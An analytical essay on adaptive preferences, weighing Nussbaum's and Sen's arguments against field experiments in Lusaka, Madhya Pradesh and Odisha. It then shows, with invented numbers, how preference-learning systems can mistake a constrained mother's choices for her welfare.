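Nussbaum sees nothing wrong with adapting as such. Children who want to fly like birds are probably better off giving up the idea. She once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and a short man may want to be a basketball star, but most people scale down such ambitions without harm. She therefore considers Elster's account too broad. She objects when people stop wanting, or never learn to want, something that everyone has a right to have. Identifying those cases requires first saying what everyone has a right to.

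Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, objects that Nussbaum never states a rule for telling which preferences are adaptive and relies instead on examples that seem obvious. Terlazzo argues that the most plausible rule behind the examples is perfectionist, meaning it assumes an objective human good that people should aim at whether or not they want it. At its broadest, the rule would count as adaptive any preference that reflects a failure to recognise the value of something on Nussbaum's list.

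That would cover many people. A woman who turned down a university place to enter a convent and a woman whose village had no school may both say they do not want more education. The broad rule treats them alike, although only the second has adapted to deprivation. A narrower rule would include only preferences that result from unjust deprivation, and Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's examples suggest this rule. To apply it, an outsider would need to know how each woman formed her preferences, which is much harder to find out than whether they match a list.

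Terlazzo also distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes people. Primary recognition respect requires the state to let people live by their own convictions. Nussbaum's approach can provide this because its political goal is capability, so nobody has to use the opportunities it protects. Secondary recognition respect requires the state not to treat people's convictions as worthless merely because they conflict with an official list. Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's approach falls short here, because although the nun is free to enter her convent, the government has in effect classed her reasons as a symptom of a problem.

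Nussbaum is at least open about her list, and in later work she explicitly rejected perfectionism. But she does not say how to get from the list to a judgement about a particular woman's state of mind, so a reader who agrees that Jayamma deserved equal pay still cannot tell whether Jayamma had adapted to unequal pay or merely despaired of changing it.

### What a few interviews can show

Nussbaum writes that she is not an empirical social scientist and that her book is not a record of sustained research. But the facts about Jayamma's working life do not depend on Nussbaum's visit alone, because Leela Gulati, who introduced her to Jayamma and translated, had been writing about brick workers for two decades. *Profile of a brick worker* (Gulati, 1977) was an early study, and *Female Labour in the Unorganised Sector* (Gulati and Gulati, 1997) returned to Jayamma herself.

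The claims about what the women believed are much less secure. Nussbaum remarks that Jayamma did not seem interested in talking, which makes it hard to know whether she lacked the idea that she was being wronged. Baber has some reason to call this part of the account "highly speculative", since Nussbaum does not report in either of her descriptions that anyone asked Jayamma whether she would have liked a kiln loader's job or thought it fair that only men could have one.

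Nussbaum also met the village women after the programme had reached them, so their earlier contentment is a reconstruction, as she signals by writing that they "apparently" felt no anger. People who have changed their minds sometimes misremember what they used to think, and women who have just benefited from a government programme may exaggerate its effects. It is also unclear how long Vasanti put up with her husband's beatings, because one chapter says that she stayed in an abusive marriage for years, while the introduction suggests that she left as he became violent.

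The cases also tend to be successes. Nussbaum admits that stories of women in self-help groups give an optimistic picture of how quickly preferences can change. Vasanti's brothers took her in and lent her money. A woman whose brothers turned her away would be less likely to reach SEWA's offices and tell Nussbaum her story.

A few cases can refute a general claim. If Vasanti hated the beatings and stayed anyway, then staying in a marriage does not prove that the marriage is good for the person who stays. If Nussbaum was right about the village women's health, their case shows that people may not complain about hunger even when it is plainly bad for them. But three cases cannot show how common either pattern is, and Jayamma's 45 years at the kiln fit both Nussbaum's explanation and Baber's.

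## Field experiments that changed privacy or control of money

Interviews could not settle whether Jayamma had stopped wanting a better job or had never had the chance to take one. Experimenters can come closer to an answer by changing one feature of people's situation and checking whether their choices change. If a wife turns down contraception when her husband is involved but accepts it when he isn't, she refused at least partly because of his involvement. Economists have run such experiments in Zambia and India. They assigned people to conditions at random, so the groups should otherwise have been alike.

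### Contraceptive vouchers in Lusaka

Zambian men want on average 0.8 more children than their wives, and many wives use contraception in secret. Ashraf, Field and Lee (2014), in *Household Bargaining and Excess Fertility*, questioned couples in poor neighbourhoods of the capital, Lusaka. Of the men who said they were doing nothing to prevent a pregnancy, 59% had wives who reported using birth control. Most women (77%) said they would prefer a method that only they knew about. Contraceptive injections are easy to hide because each one lasts three to four months and leaves no pills in the house for a husband to find.

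The researchers offered 749 married women a voucher for a free private appointment with a family planning nurse. The voucher guaranteed a short wait and a supply of contraceptive injections, which clinics often ran out of. Field workers gave it to 378 of the women in private. For the other 371, they gave it to the husband while his wife was present, and the couple could use it only if both signed.

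Ashraf and her colleagues expected the difference to matter most to women who did not want a child in the next two years and believed that their husbands wanted more children than they did. About 23% of the women met this description.

| | Wife received voucher alone | Husband received voucher, wife present |
|---|---|---|
| All women: used the voucher | 53% | 43% |
| All women: had an injection | 24% | 18% |
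| Women who disagreed with their husbands: used the voucher | 63% | 47% |
| Women who disagreed with their husbands: had an injection | 28% | 15% |

Among couples who received the voucher together, 53 of every 100 women who disagreed with their husbands did not use it. If every woman who went with her husband's consent would also have gone without his consent, about 16 of those 53 would have gone had they received the voucher alone. An observer who saw only the couples who received it together might conclude that these 16 did not want the appointment. The other 37 did not necessarily want another baby, since more than four in five women in the study were already using some form of contraception.

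Later interviews support this reading. Of the women who received the voucher alone and used it, 11% admitted that they had hidden it because their husbands would have stopped them. Another 5% seemed to have misled their husbands about what it was for. The researchers estimate that women who hid the voucher or disguised its purpose account for 60–85% of the gap between the two groups.

Involving the husband removed his wife's privacy and also gave him a veto, so the experiment cannot separate women who feared their husbands' anger from women whose husbands refused to sign. In both cases, though, the woman faced a penalty or barrier from someone else. The women who went only when they could go alone had not come to share their husbands' wishes.

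Some husbands blocked the injections even though they did not want a baby soon either. In 106 couples, both partners wanted to wait at least two years, but the wife thought her husband wanted a larger family. Among these women, 65% used the voucher and 30% had an injection if they received the voucher alone, compared with 39% and 9% if their husbands received it. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that a husband might worry about running out of time to have as many children as he wanted, or fear that his wife would learn how to hide contraception from him. He might also expect her to demand more from him while she had fewer children, because she could leave more easily.

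The effect on births was modest. According to the paper's abstract, women who received the voucher with their husbands were 27% more likely to give birth, but that figure comes from an estimate of the effect of using the voucher rather than receiving it. Over the full two years, women who received it alone mostly had their babies three to five months later than they otherwise would have.

### Lower well-being among women who could keep a secret

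By a standard economic argument, the women who received the voucher in private should have been at least as well off as the others. They could have shown it to their husbands, so they had every option the other women had, plus the option of keeping it secret. About two years later, the researchers interviewed 706 of the women again and found signs that those who had received the voucher in private were worse off.

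Among the women who had disagreed with their husbands, 51% of those who received the voucher alone said their health was good or excellent compared with other women their age, versus 73% of those whose husbands had received it. In the same two groups, 54% and 69% said they were happy. The researchers found no clear difference in satisfaction with life, and no significant difference on any of these questions among all 706 women. The abstract reports lower well-being among women who had access alone but does not mention that this result comes from a subgroup of about 155.

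Ashraf and colleagues suggest that husbands grew suspicious when no baby came, felt cheated and became harder to live with. When the researchers later showed some men a copy of the voucher, the men talked about the importance of being included. But the timing fits this explanation badly, because men in the study said that, on average, they would suspect secret contraception only after 26 months without a pregnancy, and the voucher delayed births by much less than that. The women may instead have found keeping the secret stressful. Or the joint voucher may have made the other women happier, because their husbands felt respected. Both groups received vouchers, so comparing them cannot show which group changed.

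The researchers found no increase in separation or domestic violence. However, their question about violence asked whether a husband had *ever* been violent, so it would have missed an increase in violence by men who had already hit their wives before the experiment.

If the finding is right, a wife's secret visit to the clinic shows that she preferred to go, but not how hard it is to live with a husband she must hide it from. Norma's choices about dividing money had the same limitation.

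### Wages paid into a wife's own account

India's rural employment scheme entitles each household to up to 100 days of paid work a year. In northern Madhya Pradesh, the authorities usually paid a wife's wages into an account held by the male head of the household. In one group of villages there, 70% of women said their husband had the main say over whether they worked. In *On Her Own Account*, Field, Pande and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of paying the wages to the women who earned them.

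The researchers identified 5,851 couples in 197 clusters of villages. Someone in each couple's household had worked for the scheme, and the wife had no bank account of her own. In some places they only helped women to open accounts. In others they also arranged for the scheme to pay wages directly into those accounts, or invited women to a two-hour session on how to use a local banking kiosk, or did both. Another group of villages received none of this help.

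Field and her colleagues mainly compared women who received an account, direct payment and training with women who received only an account. The comparison matters because a woman can own an account without controlling money. According to *Trapped by the Lack of Control Over Savings*, many studies have found that women readily open accounts but rarely use them.

The researchers combined several measures of work, such as earnings and months worked, into one score. Direct payment with training raised women's scores by 0.11 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, this would move a woman from the middle of the comparison group to about the 54th percentile. The effect was nearly twice as large, at 0.21, for women who had never worked for the scheme, and it lasted, at 0.23 after about a year and 0.19 after three. For the other women it faded,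 perhaps because the government had by then begun to pay more women directly.

Husbands also did more work for the scheme. *Impact of Financial Control on Women's Labor Supply and Gender Norms*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of economists who run such experiments, suggests that the husbands were making up for income their wives now controlled.

Simple theories of bargaining instead predict that a wife with more power will claim more of the family's money and use some of it to work less. VoxDev's *Empowering women through direct digital wage payments* (2019) proposes that some wives had been staying at home to appease husbands who would lose face if their wives worked.

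Their model makes this precise. Let *F* be what it costs a wife to go against her own beliefs and face her neighbours' disapproval, and *M* the similar cost to her husband. Let *μ* be the weight that she gives to her own costs, and 1 − *μ* the weight that she gives to his. A stronger bargaining position raises *μ*. She goes to work if what she gains from it is greater than:

*F* + [(1 − *μ*) ÷ *μ*] × *M*

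Suppose, with invented numbers, that working is worth 10 to her, *F* is 3 and *M* is 5. If *μ* is 0.4, her husband's cost is multiplied by 1.5. The total is 3 + 7.5 = 10.5, which is more than 10, so she stays at home. If control of her wages raises *μ* to 0.5, the total falls to 8 and she takes the job, even though neither of them has changed their mind about working wives.

The women did more private work as well as more work on the scheme, and by the third year the gain for women new to the scheme came entirely from private jobs. This favours the explanation based on husbands' reputations over a simpler one, that women had little reason to earn wages because their husbands had been taking their pay. If the simpler explanation were right, women should have moved from private jobs to the scheme, because private employers still paid in cash. But a woman who had learned to use her own account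 might also have found it easier to keep her cash earnings.

On either explanation, the women who took jobs when the terms improved had been staying at home because the terms were bad, rather than out of a fixed belief that wives should not work. This supports Agarwal's view that many women mainly lack the power to act on interests they already recognise. But it does not show that the new workers were better off overall, since they may have kept all their housework and had less time to rest.

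### How attitudes changed with work

Three years after the experiment began, the researchers described two imaginary families from the respondent's village, one in which the wife worked for pay and one in which she stayed at home. Respondents said which woman was the better wife and mother and which man was the better husband. They also said whether they would want a daughter-in-law who wished to work.

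Women who received direct payment and training approved of working wives 0.10 standard deviations more than women who received only an account. Husbands' own opinions did not change measurably, but they expected less disapproval from others. J-PAL writes that husbands became less likely to oppose their wives' working, which goes beyond what the men's answers show.

Men had probably been overestimating that disapproval. In the villages where women received only accounts, men thought 57% of the community would think badly of a working woman's husband, yet only a third of men there said that women cannot go out to work. The two questions differ, so the exact size of the gap means little. The gap still suggests that a custom can survive partly because people overestimate their neighbours' support for it. The same may happen when sisters give up land.

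The change in women's opinions gives Sen some support, since it suggests that their earlier views depended partly on their circumstances. The change was largest among women who had never worked for the scheme, as one would expect if having a job changed their minds. But Field and colleagues measured these attitudes only in the third year, so they cannot show whether the women changed their minds before or after they started work. People also tend to approve of what they already do, so a woman who praises working wives after getting a job may have adapted to her new life just as she had adapted to her old one. The journal version, *On Her Own Account* (2021), keeps the main conclusion that women's views of work became more liberal and that people's ideas of what their community thinks also shifted.

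### Ten minutes of another caste's work

In India, people associate many kinds of manual work with particular castes. In rural Odisha, on the east coast, they associate washing clothes with the Dhoba caste, mending leather shoes with the Mochi, and sweeping latrines with the Hadi, whom local people rank lowest of the three. *Does Identity Affect Labor Supply?* (Oh, 2021), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2023, examined whether labourers would turn down a day's pay to avoid such tasks.

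The main experiment involved 630 men from seven castes. Six of the castes were Scheduled Castes, the official category for groups that other Hindus historically treated as untouchable. Oh approached the men in the slack farming season, when they found only about two days of paid work a week, and described a series of one-day jobs. Each job paid 300 rupees for five hours. The men would spend most of that time making paper bags, which has no link to caste, and the rest, from ten minutes to an hour and a half, on a second task.

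Some of the second tasks were associated with one of the three castes. Others, such as washing farm tools, mending grass mats or sweeping animal sheds, needed similar skills but had no strong link to any caste. Each man said whether he would accept each job on the list. Oh then drew one job at random and offered it to the man only if he had accepted it, which gave him a reason to answer truthfully.

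Men accepted tasks associated with their own caste about as often as the matching neutral tasks, roughly 72% of the time. Acceptance was 23 percentage points lower than for the neutral task when the task was associated with a higher-ranked caste, and 51 points lower when it was associated with a lower-ranked one. The length of the task mattered much less, and many men who would not sweep latrines for an hour and a half would not do it for ten minutes.

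In a smaller experiment, Oh tried to find how large a bonus men would need to accept work linked to another caste. She hired 106 men to make paper bags and offered them bonuses to switch to another task for part of the day. The largest bonus was 3,000 rupees, ten times their daily wage and close to what they could earn in a month at that time of year. Even for that amount, 43% refused to spend ten minutes on work linked to another caste. For the neutral tasks, 15% refused, so caste accounts for about 28 percentage points of the 43%.

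Most of the men either agreed to the work for 30 rupees or less or refused it at every price, and only about a fifth were in between. The work is therefore unlikely to have been simply very unpleasant, because the men would then have asked for many different amounts. Some men seem instead to have followed a rule of refusing the work, while others did not.

Refusing an offer meant giving up less money than the bonus suggests, though, because only one of each man's answers would count. Each man answered questions about seven tasks, three lengths of time and ten bonuses, which makes 210 combinations. If all were equally likely, a man who refused every offer of caste-linked work gave up about 240 rupees in bonuses on average, which is less than a day's wage. Some men might have found 3,000 rupees easier to refuse in a long list of offers than with the cash in front of them. But men in the main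 experiment tended to change their minds in the opposite direction, and many who had accepted a job linked to another caste did not turn up to do it.

### Refusing when the neighbours would not know

Oh's experiment also varied whether other people would learn the men's answers. In some villages, surveyors told the men that a public meeting would discuss all their answers. In others, they promised to keep the answers secret, except for those about washing farm tools. In every village, the men would do the second task out of other workers' sight.

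Secrecy made no measurable difference in either experiment. Oh describes an earlier study of similar labourers in Odisha, by Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy, in which men were more willing to work for less than the usual wage if nobody would know. Neighbours seem to enforce the rule against undercutting wages, while many men seem to hold themselves to the rule about caste.

The estimates behind this conclusion are not very precise, so publicity could have widened the gap for tasks of higher-ranked castes by as much as 18 points without a clear effect appearing in the data. Some men may also not have believed the promise of secrecy, and all of them still had to give their answers to a surveyor.

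Their explanations are consistent with the experiment's result, however. Oh asked men who had refused every job involving a particular caste-linked task why they had done so. Half mentioned only their own shame or the idea that the work was for another caste, and another quarter mentioned such reasons along with other people's reactions. Only 7% mentioned nothing but what others would think. In a separate survey, villagers' own opinions of people who broke caste rules were very close to what they thought their neighbours' opinions would be. If most men already agree with a rule, keeping their answers secret gives them no reason to break it.

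The vouchers in Lusaka therefore reveal more about motive than the jobs in Odisha. When some women went to the clinic only because they could go alone, their husbands must have been part of what held the others back. When men refuse caste-linked work even in secret, the explanation could be any of the following:

- A man may believe that the work is wrong for someone of his caste and refuse even if doing it would not upset him. That would be commitment in Sen's sense.
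- He may expect to feel disgusted or ashamed. In that case he is avoiding a penalty from his own conscience, and refusing protects his welfare.
- He may have grown up where nobody of his caste did such work and never considered doing it. That would be closer to an adaptive preference.

Privacy might correct what a preference learner infers about the women in Lusaka, but it would not help with these men because it cannot separate the possible explanations for their refusals. The all-or-nothing pattern of refusals makes mild discomfort an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the men would keep their rule after careful thought or would have adopted it in a less unequal society.

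### Refusing another caste's work and accepting one's own place

Hadi men sweep latrines, and other men refuse to. Both groups may be following the same caste rules and may be worse off for it, but the reasons to object differ between the two cases.

A Hadi man who thinks he is fit only to sweep latrines has accepted a low opinion of himself that benefits other people. The main reason to doubt his preference is his own good. Someone who offers him better work, or tells him he is entitled to it, is trying to give him something he has been denied. A Kaibarta man, from the highest-ranked of the seven castes, may lose money by refusing to touch a latrine brush, but his refusal also implies that the work and the people who do it are beneath him. If enough men refuse, the Hadi are left with the work and its stigma. The main reason to give the Kaibarta man's preference less weight is this harm to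 the Hadi.

This does not mean that anyone should make him sweep latrines. He can be free to turn down a job without being entitled to have an employer reserve all such jobs for the Hadi. Harsanyi left malicious preferences out of his total, and a preference that depends on other people's low status raises a similar problem even when its holder feels no malice. The men in the main experiment were heads of households, so the loss also fell on their wives and children, who would have shared the wages they refused.

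The contrast is less clear for the other men, because most of them also belonged to castes that others look down on. They may refuse to clean latrines out of self-respect. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the movement against untouchability, urged people from these castes to give up the degrading work that custom assigned them. A Pana man who refuses a Hadi's task might be looking down on the Hadi, or he might be refusing to be treated the way Hadi are.

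Oh found some evidence of the first attitude. She asked men about short-story characters who broke caste rules, such as those on marriage or sharing food. Men who disapproved of most of these characters were especially likely to refuse the work of lower-ranked castes, even when she counted only the stories unrelated to jobs. Since sharing a meal has little to do with degrading work, these men's refusals probably reflect a belief in caste hierarchy. But less traditional men often refused the same tasks, and some may have had better reasons.

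Men who had accepted their own low rank are harder to identify in the experiment. A Hadi man who agreed to sweep latrines may simply have needed the 300 rupees. The men who turned down a day's pay to avoid work that belonged to a caste above their own are more revealing, because some may have felt that such work was not for people like them. But Oh points out that villagers usually had more experience of their own caste's tasks, so a man who had never mended a leather shoe might have refused for that reason alone.

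## A learning system trained on one woman's choices

Oh could vary the jobs she offered the men in Odisha and ask them why they refused. A preference learner often has only a record of people's options and choices. The following hypothetical example, with invented numbers, shows how such a system can draw the wrong conclusions about a woman who puts her family first.

A mother on a low income manages her money with an app. Each month she can afford either treatment for her own chronic illness or tutoring for her son. A month of either is worth 3 units of welfare to the person who receives it and nothing to the other. She picks tutoring nine times in ten.

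### From nine choices in ten to a number

Designers usually allow for people's occasional slips with the logistic choice rule, which AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality. Let *U* be the value that explains her choices, and let exp(*x*) mean the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Then:

*P*(tutoring) = exp(*βU*(tutoring)) ÷ [exp(*βU*(tutoring)) + exp(*βU*(treatment))]

The number *β* measures how reliably she picks the option with the higher value. If *β* is 0, she chooses at random, and as *β* grows, she picks the lower-value option less often.

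With *β* set to 1, the odds of her choosing tutoring over treatment are exp(*U*(tutoring) − *U*(treatment)). These odds are 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so the difference in value is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2.

That number predicts her next choice well. Designers who equate choice with welfare, however, would conclude that tutoring is 2.2 units better *for her* than treatment. It is actually 3 units worse, leaving aside anything she might suffer for choosing treatment. If her son's progress delights her, tutoring does her some good too. But the system's figure would be right only if tutoring were worth 5.2 units to her, which is more than it is worth to him.

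Designers of recommender systems often make this leap. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that researchers justify these systems by the welfare they produce, without a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. The usual tests would not expose the problem. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the main measures of success, such as how often people click on a recommendation, rely on the assumption that behaviour accurately reflects satisfaction. An app that keeps recommending tutoring to this mother would therefore score very well.

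The example fits chatbots less closely. Developers use the same rule to train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these people usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than say what they want for themselves. A personal assistant that learns from its user's purchases and requests is much more like the app.

A longer record would not correct the error. After ten choices, nine of them for tutoring, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 4.3. With 1,000 choices in the same proportion, perhaps from a hundred similar women, it runs from 2.0 to 2.4. The true difference in the mother's welfare is −3, which is outside both intervals.

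### Three mothers who would choose the same way

Many different goals can explain the same behaviour. Gabriel (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this problem degeneracy in 2000.

Let *w* be the weight the mother gives to her own welfare and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to her son's. Let *k* be the role penalty she would face for choosing treatment, such as her in-laws' contempt. In her decision, tutoring then counts for 3(1 − *w*) and treatment for 3*w* − *k*. The difference is:

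3(1 − *w*) − (3*w* − *k*) = 3 − 6*w* + *k*

Her choices show only that this adds up to 2.2. One equation cannot determine both *w* and *k*, so women with very different values of *w* and *k* fit it equally well.

| | Weight on her own welfare | Role penalty | Chooses treatment now | Chooses treatment if only the penalty disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts her son far ahead of herself | 0.13 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
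| Weighs them equally but fears blame | 0.5 | 2.2 | 10% | 50% |
| Thinks only of herself but fears severe blame | 1 | 5.2 | 10% | 95% |

The mother who thinks only of herself is in the same position as the sister who signs away her land because she may need her brother's protection. The system's figure is correct for the mother only in the sense that tutoring leaves her 2.2 units better off than treatment while the penalty lasts. Treatment without the penalty would be better for her than either, but an app that keeps recommending tutoring does nothing to remove the penalty.

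The mathematics even allows for a mother who tries to get what she values least. If *β* is −1 instead of 1, the same record implies that she values treatment 2.2 units *more* than tutoring. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out such absurd ones. We would reject this explanation for a real mother because of what we already know about people, not because of anything in her record of purchases.

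### When only the penalty disappears

Suppose the only penalty the mother feared was other people's blame, and she can now choose in complete secrecy. This resembles the study in which Ashraf and her colleagues gave women in Lusaka vouchers in private. If she still chooses treatment 10% of the time, her choices fit a mother who puts her son far ahead of herself. If she chooses it 50% of the time, they fit one who weighs the two equally. Choosing it 23% of the time would suggest something in between, with a weight of 0.3 on her own welfare and a penalty of 1.

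The system would learn a great deal from such a test about mothers whose choices change, but much less about those whose choices stay the same.

Suppose two women both give their own welfare a weight of 0.13. One has always had good medical care, has thought hard about what she owes her son, and believes that his education should come before her health. The other grew up among women who went untreated, and it has never occurred to her that her own illness might be worth spending money on. Most people would want an app to respect the first woman's decision but would be uneasy if it treated the second woman's decision the same way.

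The logistic rule includes only a woman's current weights, not how she came to have them. It therefore predicts the same choices for both women from every menu, whatever the penalties. Testing them with further options would not help tell them apart. An observer would need other evidence, such as their histories or how each woman chose after her circumstances had improved.

Guilt complicates the test further. A mother who weighs both welfares equally but would be ashamed to spend money on herself would feel that shame even in private. Her choices would stay at 10%, and the system would wrongly estimate that she gives her own welfare little weight. Many of the men in Odisha who refused another caste's work even in secret may have been avoiding similar shame.

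### How the mistake feeds itself

Suppose the app recommends only options it predicts the user will accept at least 30% of the time. After ten months its prediction for treatment is 10%, so it stops offering treatment. For the next 30 months it offers only tutoring, and the mother takes it every time. If the system counts these months as further choices of tutoring over treatment, her record becomes 39 to 1. The estimated advantage of tutoring rises from 2.2 to about 3.7, the natural logarithm of 39, although she never turned down treatment during those 30 months.

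A more careful designer would record that treatment was not on offer. When a menu has only one item, the logistic rule gives that item a probability of 100% whatever its value, so the system's estimate stays at 2.2 throughout the 30 months. It would stay there even if her life had changed, for example if the relative who would have blamed her had moved away in the second year and she would now choose treatment half the time.

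The designer could catch a change like this one by having the app occasionally offer treatment again. But if the relative is still there, the mother will refuse nine times in ten, and each refusal will look like more evidence that she does not need treatment.

The error can also spread to other women. Suppose the app groups her with 99 women of similar age, income and family size. Sixty of the hundred choose treatment 10% of the time and the other forty choose it 50% of the time, so the average is 26%. That is below the 30% cut-off, so all hundred lose the option. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) warns that a system trained on historical patterns may reinforce the conditions that produced them, even if its statistics are accurate.

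Some researchers would solve this by having the system learn each person's preferences separately. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that this serves people with minority preferences better and respects their right to define their own values rather than have dominant norms imposed on them. It would help the forty women who often choose treatment, but not the mother in the example, because the misleading record is her own. The paper also counts it as a benefit that a personalised system can apply what it has learned automatically, so that users don't have to repeat themselves. The mother would then be asked less often whether she wants treatment.

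So far the app has changed only what the mother can choose. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled what might happen if an assistant also influenced its user's values. In a simplified version of their model, *V* is a value the user holds, *M* is the assistant's estimate of it, and *E* is the value that would suit her present circumstances best. In each round they change as follows:

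new *V* = *V* + *α*(*M* − *V*) + *l*(*E* − *V*)

new *M* = (1 − *λ*)*M* + *λV*

Here *α* is the strength of the assistant's influence, *l* is how fast the user learns from her surroundings, and *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. The full model also includes random exploration and the influence of other people.

Let *V* be the weight the mother gives to her own health, and suppose that *V* and *M* both start at 0.13. A good clinic opens nearby and her neighbours begin to use it, so *E* is now 0.5. Let *l* be 0.1. Without an assistant, *V* rises to about 0.37 after ten rounds. With an assistant that has an influence of 0.3 and updates at a slow rate of 0.05, *V* reaches only about 0.24 in the same time, though it would eventually reach 0.5. If the assistant never updates its estimate, *V* settles at about 0.22.

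Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in. In their model, people use an assistant more when its estimate of their values is close to their current values, so they may keep relying on such an assistant. The mother would find that it understood her perfectly, even though neither her values nor its estimate of them had adjusted to her new circumstances.

This is a model, not an observation of real users. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and others in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. The experiment shows that AI can change what people think, but there the AI moved people away from their existing beliefs, whereas lock-in requires it to pull them back towards those beliefs.

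The model also assumes that people do better when their values suit their surroundings. In a village where everyone punishes a mother who spends money on herself, the value that suits her surroundings may be 0.13. She would then be well adjusted by the model's measure, which is what worried Sen. Tomašev and colleagues do say that resisting social pressure can be morally necessary and that they are not making ethical prescriptions.

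### Options she never had

So far, the mother could have bought the treatment. Suppose instead that the clinic is a day's journey away and she cannot leave her children. Her only real options each month are to pay for tutoring or keep the money, and she pays for tutoring. She would take the treatment if she could get to it, but because the app lists the clinic, the system records that she has rejected it.

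*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of mistake. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one he notices. A robot that assumes he also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that he likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and her colleagues tested the idea with simulated people and robots on four small grids with lava on some squares. The simulated person picked the best route from a limited set. The robot assumed a different set, inferred from the person's choice what the person valued, and planned its own route accordingly. The researchers measured how much worse the robot did, by the person's real values, than if it had known the person's true options.

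The typical loss was zero, because the robot's mistaken beliefs often led it to the same route anyway, but some errors caused large losses. When the best route was on the robot's menu but not the person's, the average loss was 0.23 if the robot's menu also contained everything on the person's, and 2.06 if the two menus overlapped only in part. With partial overlap, the worst loss was nearly 25.

This happens because the best route available to a person can be the worst of the routes the robot assumes they could have taken. If someone has only two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava, the robot infers that they are seeking out lava when they are trying to avoid it.

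The mother is in this position if the app's menu contains only treatment and tutoring. She values tutoring less than treatment but always buys tutoring. If the system's model also included the option of keeping the money, it would at least correctly infer that she prefers tutoring to nothing, though it would still be wrong about treatment. A month in which she bought neither would reveal a problem, because the model without that option treats buying neither as impossible.

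Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming a large menu, because this makes the worst errors less likely. The advice suits poor people less well than people with good options, since every unavailable clinic, school or job on the list becomes one more thing they appear to have turned down. In the simulations, too, assuming too large a menu did no harm on average if the person could really take the best route, but it was harmful if the person could not. The researchers mostly drew the menus at random, so their results show how the error works but not how often it happens to real people.

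### Sen's argument in writing about AI

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, brought Sen's argument into the debate over what AI systems should aim at. He distinguished between following people's instructions, their intentions, their revealed preferences, the preferences they would have if informed and rational, their interests, and moral values. He objected to revealed preferences partly because people sometimes want things that harm themselves or others. He also quoted Sen on people who become reconciled to deprivation, and warned that a system responding to their preferences could act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination".

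A system that served the mother's interests, as Gabriel describes them, would recommend treatment. His examples of what makes a life go well include health, nutrition, education and a sense of self-worth, and he refers to the capability approach. He adds that people's interests conflict, so a system also needs some principle for weighing them. Here, the mother's interest in treatment conflicts with her son's interest in his education.

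Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when someone's preferences adapt to oppressive surroundings, the new preference is no better informed than the old one, so favouring informed preferences doesn't help a system choose between them. They also distinguish people's welfare preferences, which concern only their own good, from their judgements about what is best overall. The mother's purchases may express an overall judgement, but the app treats them as expressing a welfare preference.

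Later work puts more emphasis on pressure from other people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that choosing a career over relationships looks the same whether the choice comes from ambition or from social pressure. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) mentions both preferences that have adapted to constrained circumstances and actions that don't match people's values because their environment leaves them little choice. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) adds that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it has created or narrowed. *Justice After Identity* (2026) concludes that preferences are relevant evidence for alignment but cannot be its final standard, partly because they may be "adapted to oppressive conditions".

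These writers mostly state the point briefly and rely on Sen or Nussbaum for it. Their claims therefore have the same weaknesses as the original evidence, which does not show how common adaptation is. Emphasizing adaptation can also mislead designers. If Agarwal is right, many women already know that they want the treatment, and a designer who tried to correct their wants would be solving the wrong problem. The remarks by Li and by Edelman and colleagues about constraint and pressure fit these women better.

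*Constructive Alignment* goes further. It cites public health campaigns against smoking, along with feminist and critical race scholarship on how power relations influence what people want in work, care and obedience, and argues that in both areas people see deliberate efforts to change distorted preferences as necessary. Campaigners against smoking can cite lung cancer as evidence of harm, but the app would need evidence beyond the mother's purchases that her preference was distorted before trying to change it.

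### Whether better models of choice would solve it

Many AI researchers would reply that the problem is a crude model of choice. Real people misjudge probabilities, fear losses and react to the wording of a question, and the logistic rule treats all this as random slips. Researchers have therefore tried adding known biases to their models, or having the system learn people's biases along with their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend models in which people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Such a model can identify a failed plan as a failure and give more weight to decisions people thought about longer.

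These improvements would help with a shopper who overlooks the cheaper peanuts. But the mother, like the sister who paid her brother's school fees, may not be making a mistake. If she worries for a week each month before paying the tutor, a system that gives more weight to careful decisions will count her choice as even stronger evidence that tutoring is good for her.

A more promising kind of model, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss, gives people goals that include other people's welfare. A system using such a model can at least represent the possibility that the mother is giving up treatment that would be good for her. It could also distinguish between possible motives, without removing the penalty, by observing choices with different stakes. Suppose her illness gets worse, so that treatment is worth 6 units to her, while tutoring is still worth 3 to her son. A mother who puts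 him far ahead of herself would then choose treatment 14% of the time. One who weighs them equally but fears blame would choose it 33% of the time, and one who thinks only of herself but fears severe blame would choose it 69% of the time.

So the reply is partly right, but this method requires two facts that the system cannot learn from choices. It must learn from a doctor, or some other source outside her record, that treatment has risen in value from 3 units to 6. It must also know how the penalty changes. Neighbours who would blame a mother for treating her backache may not blame her for treating cancer. If the blame fades as she gets sicker, she will choose treatment more often, and the system may overestimate how much weight she gives her own welfare.

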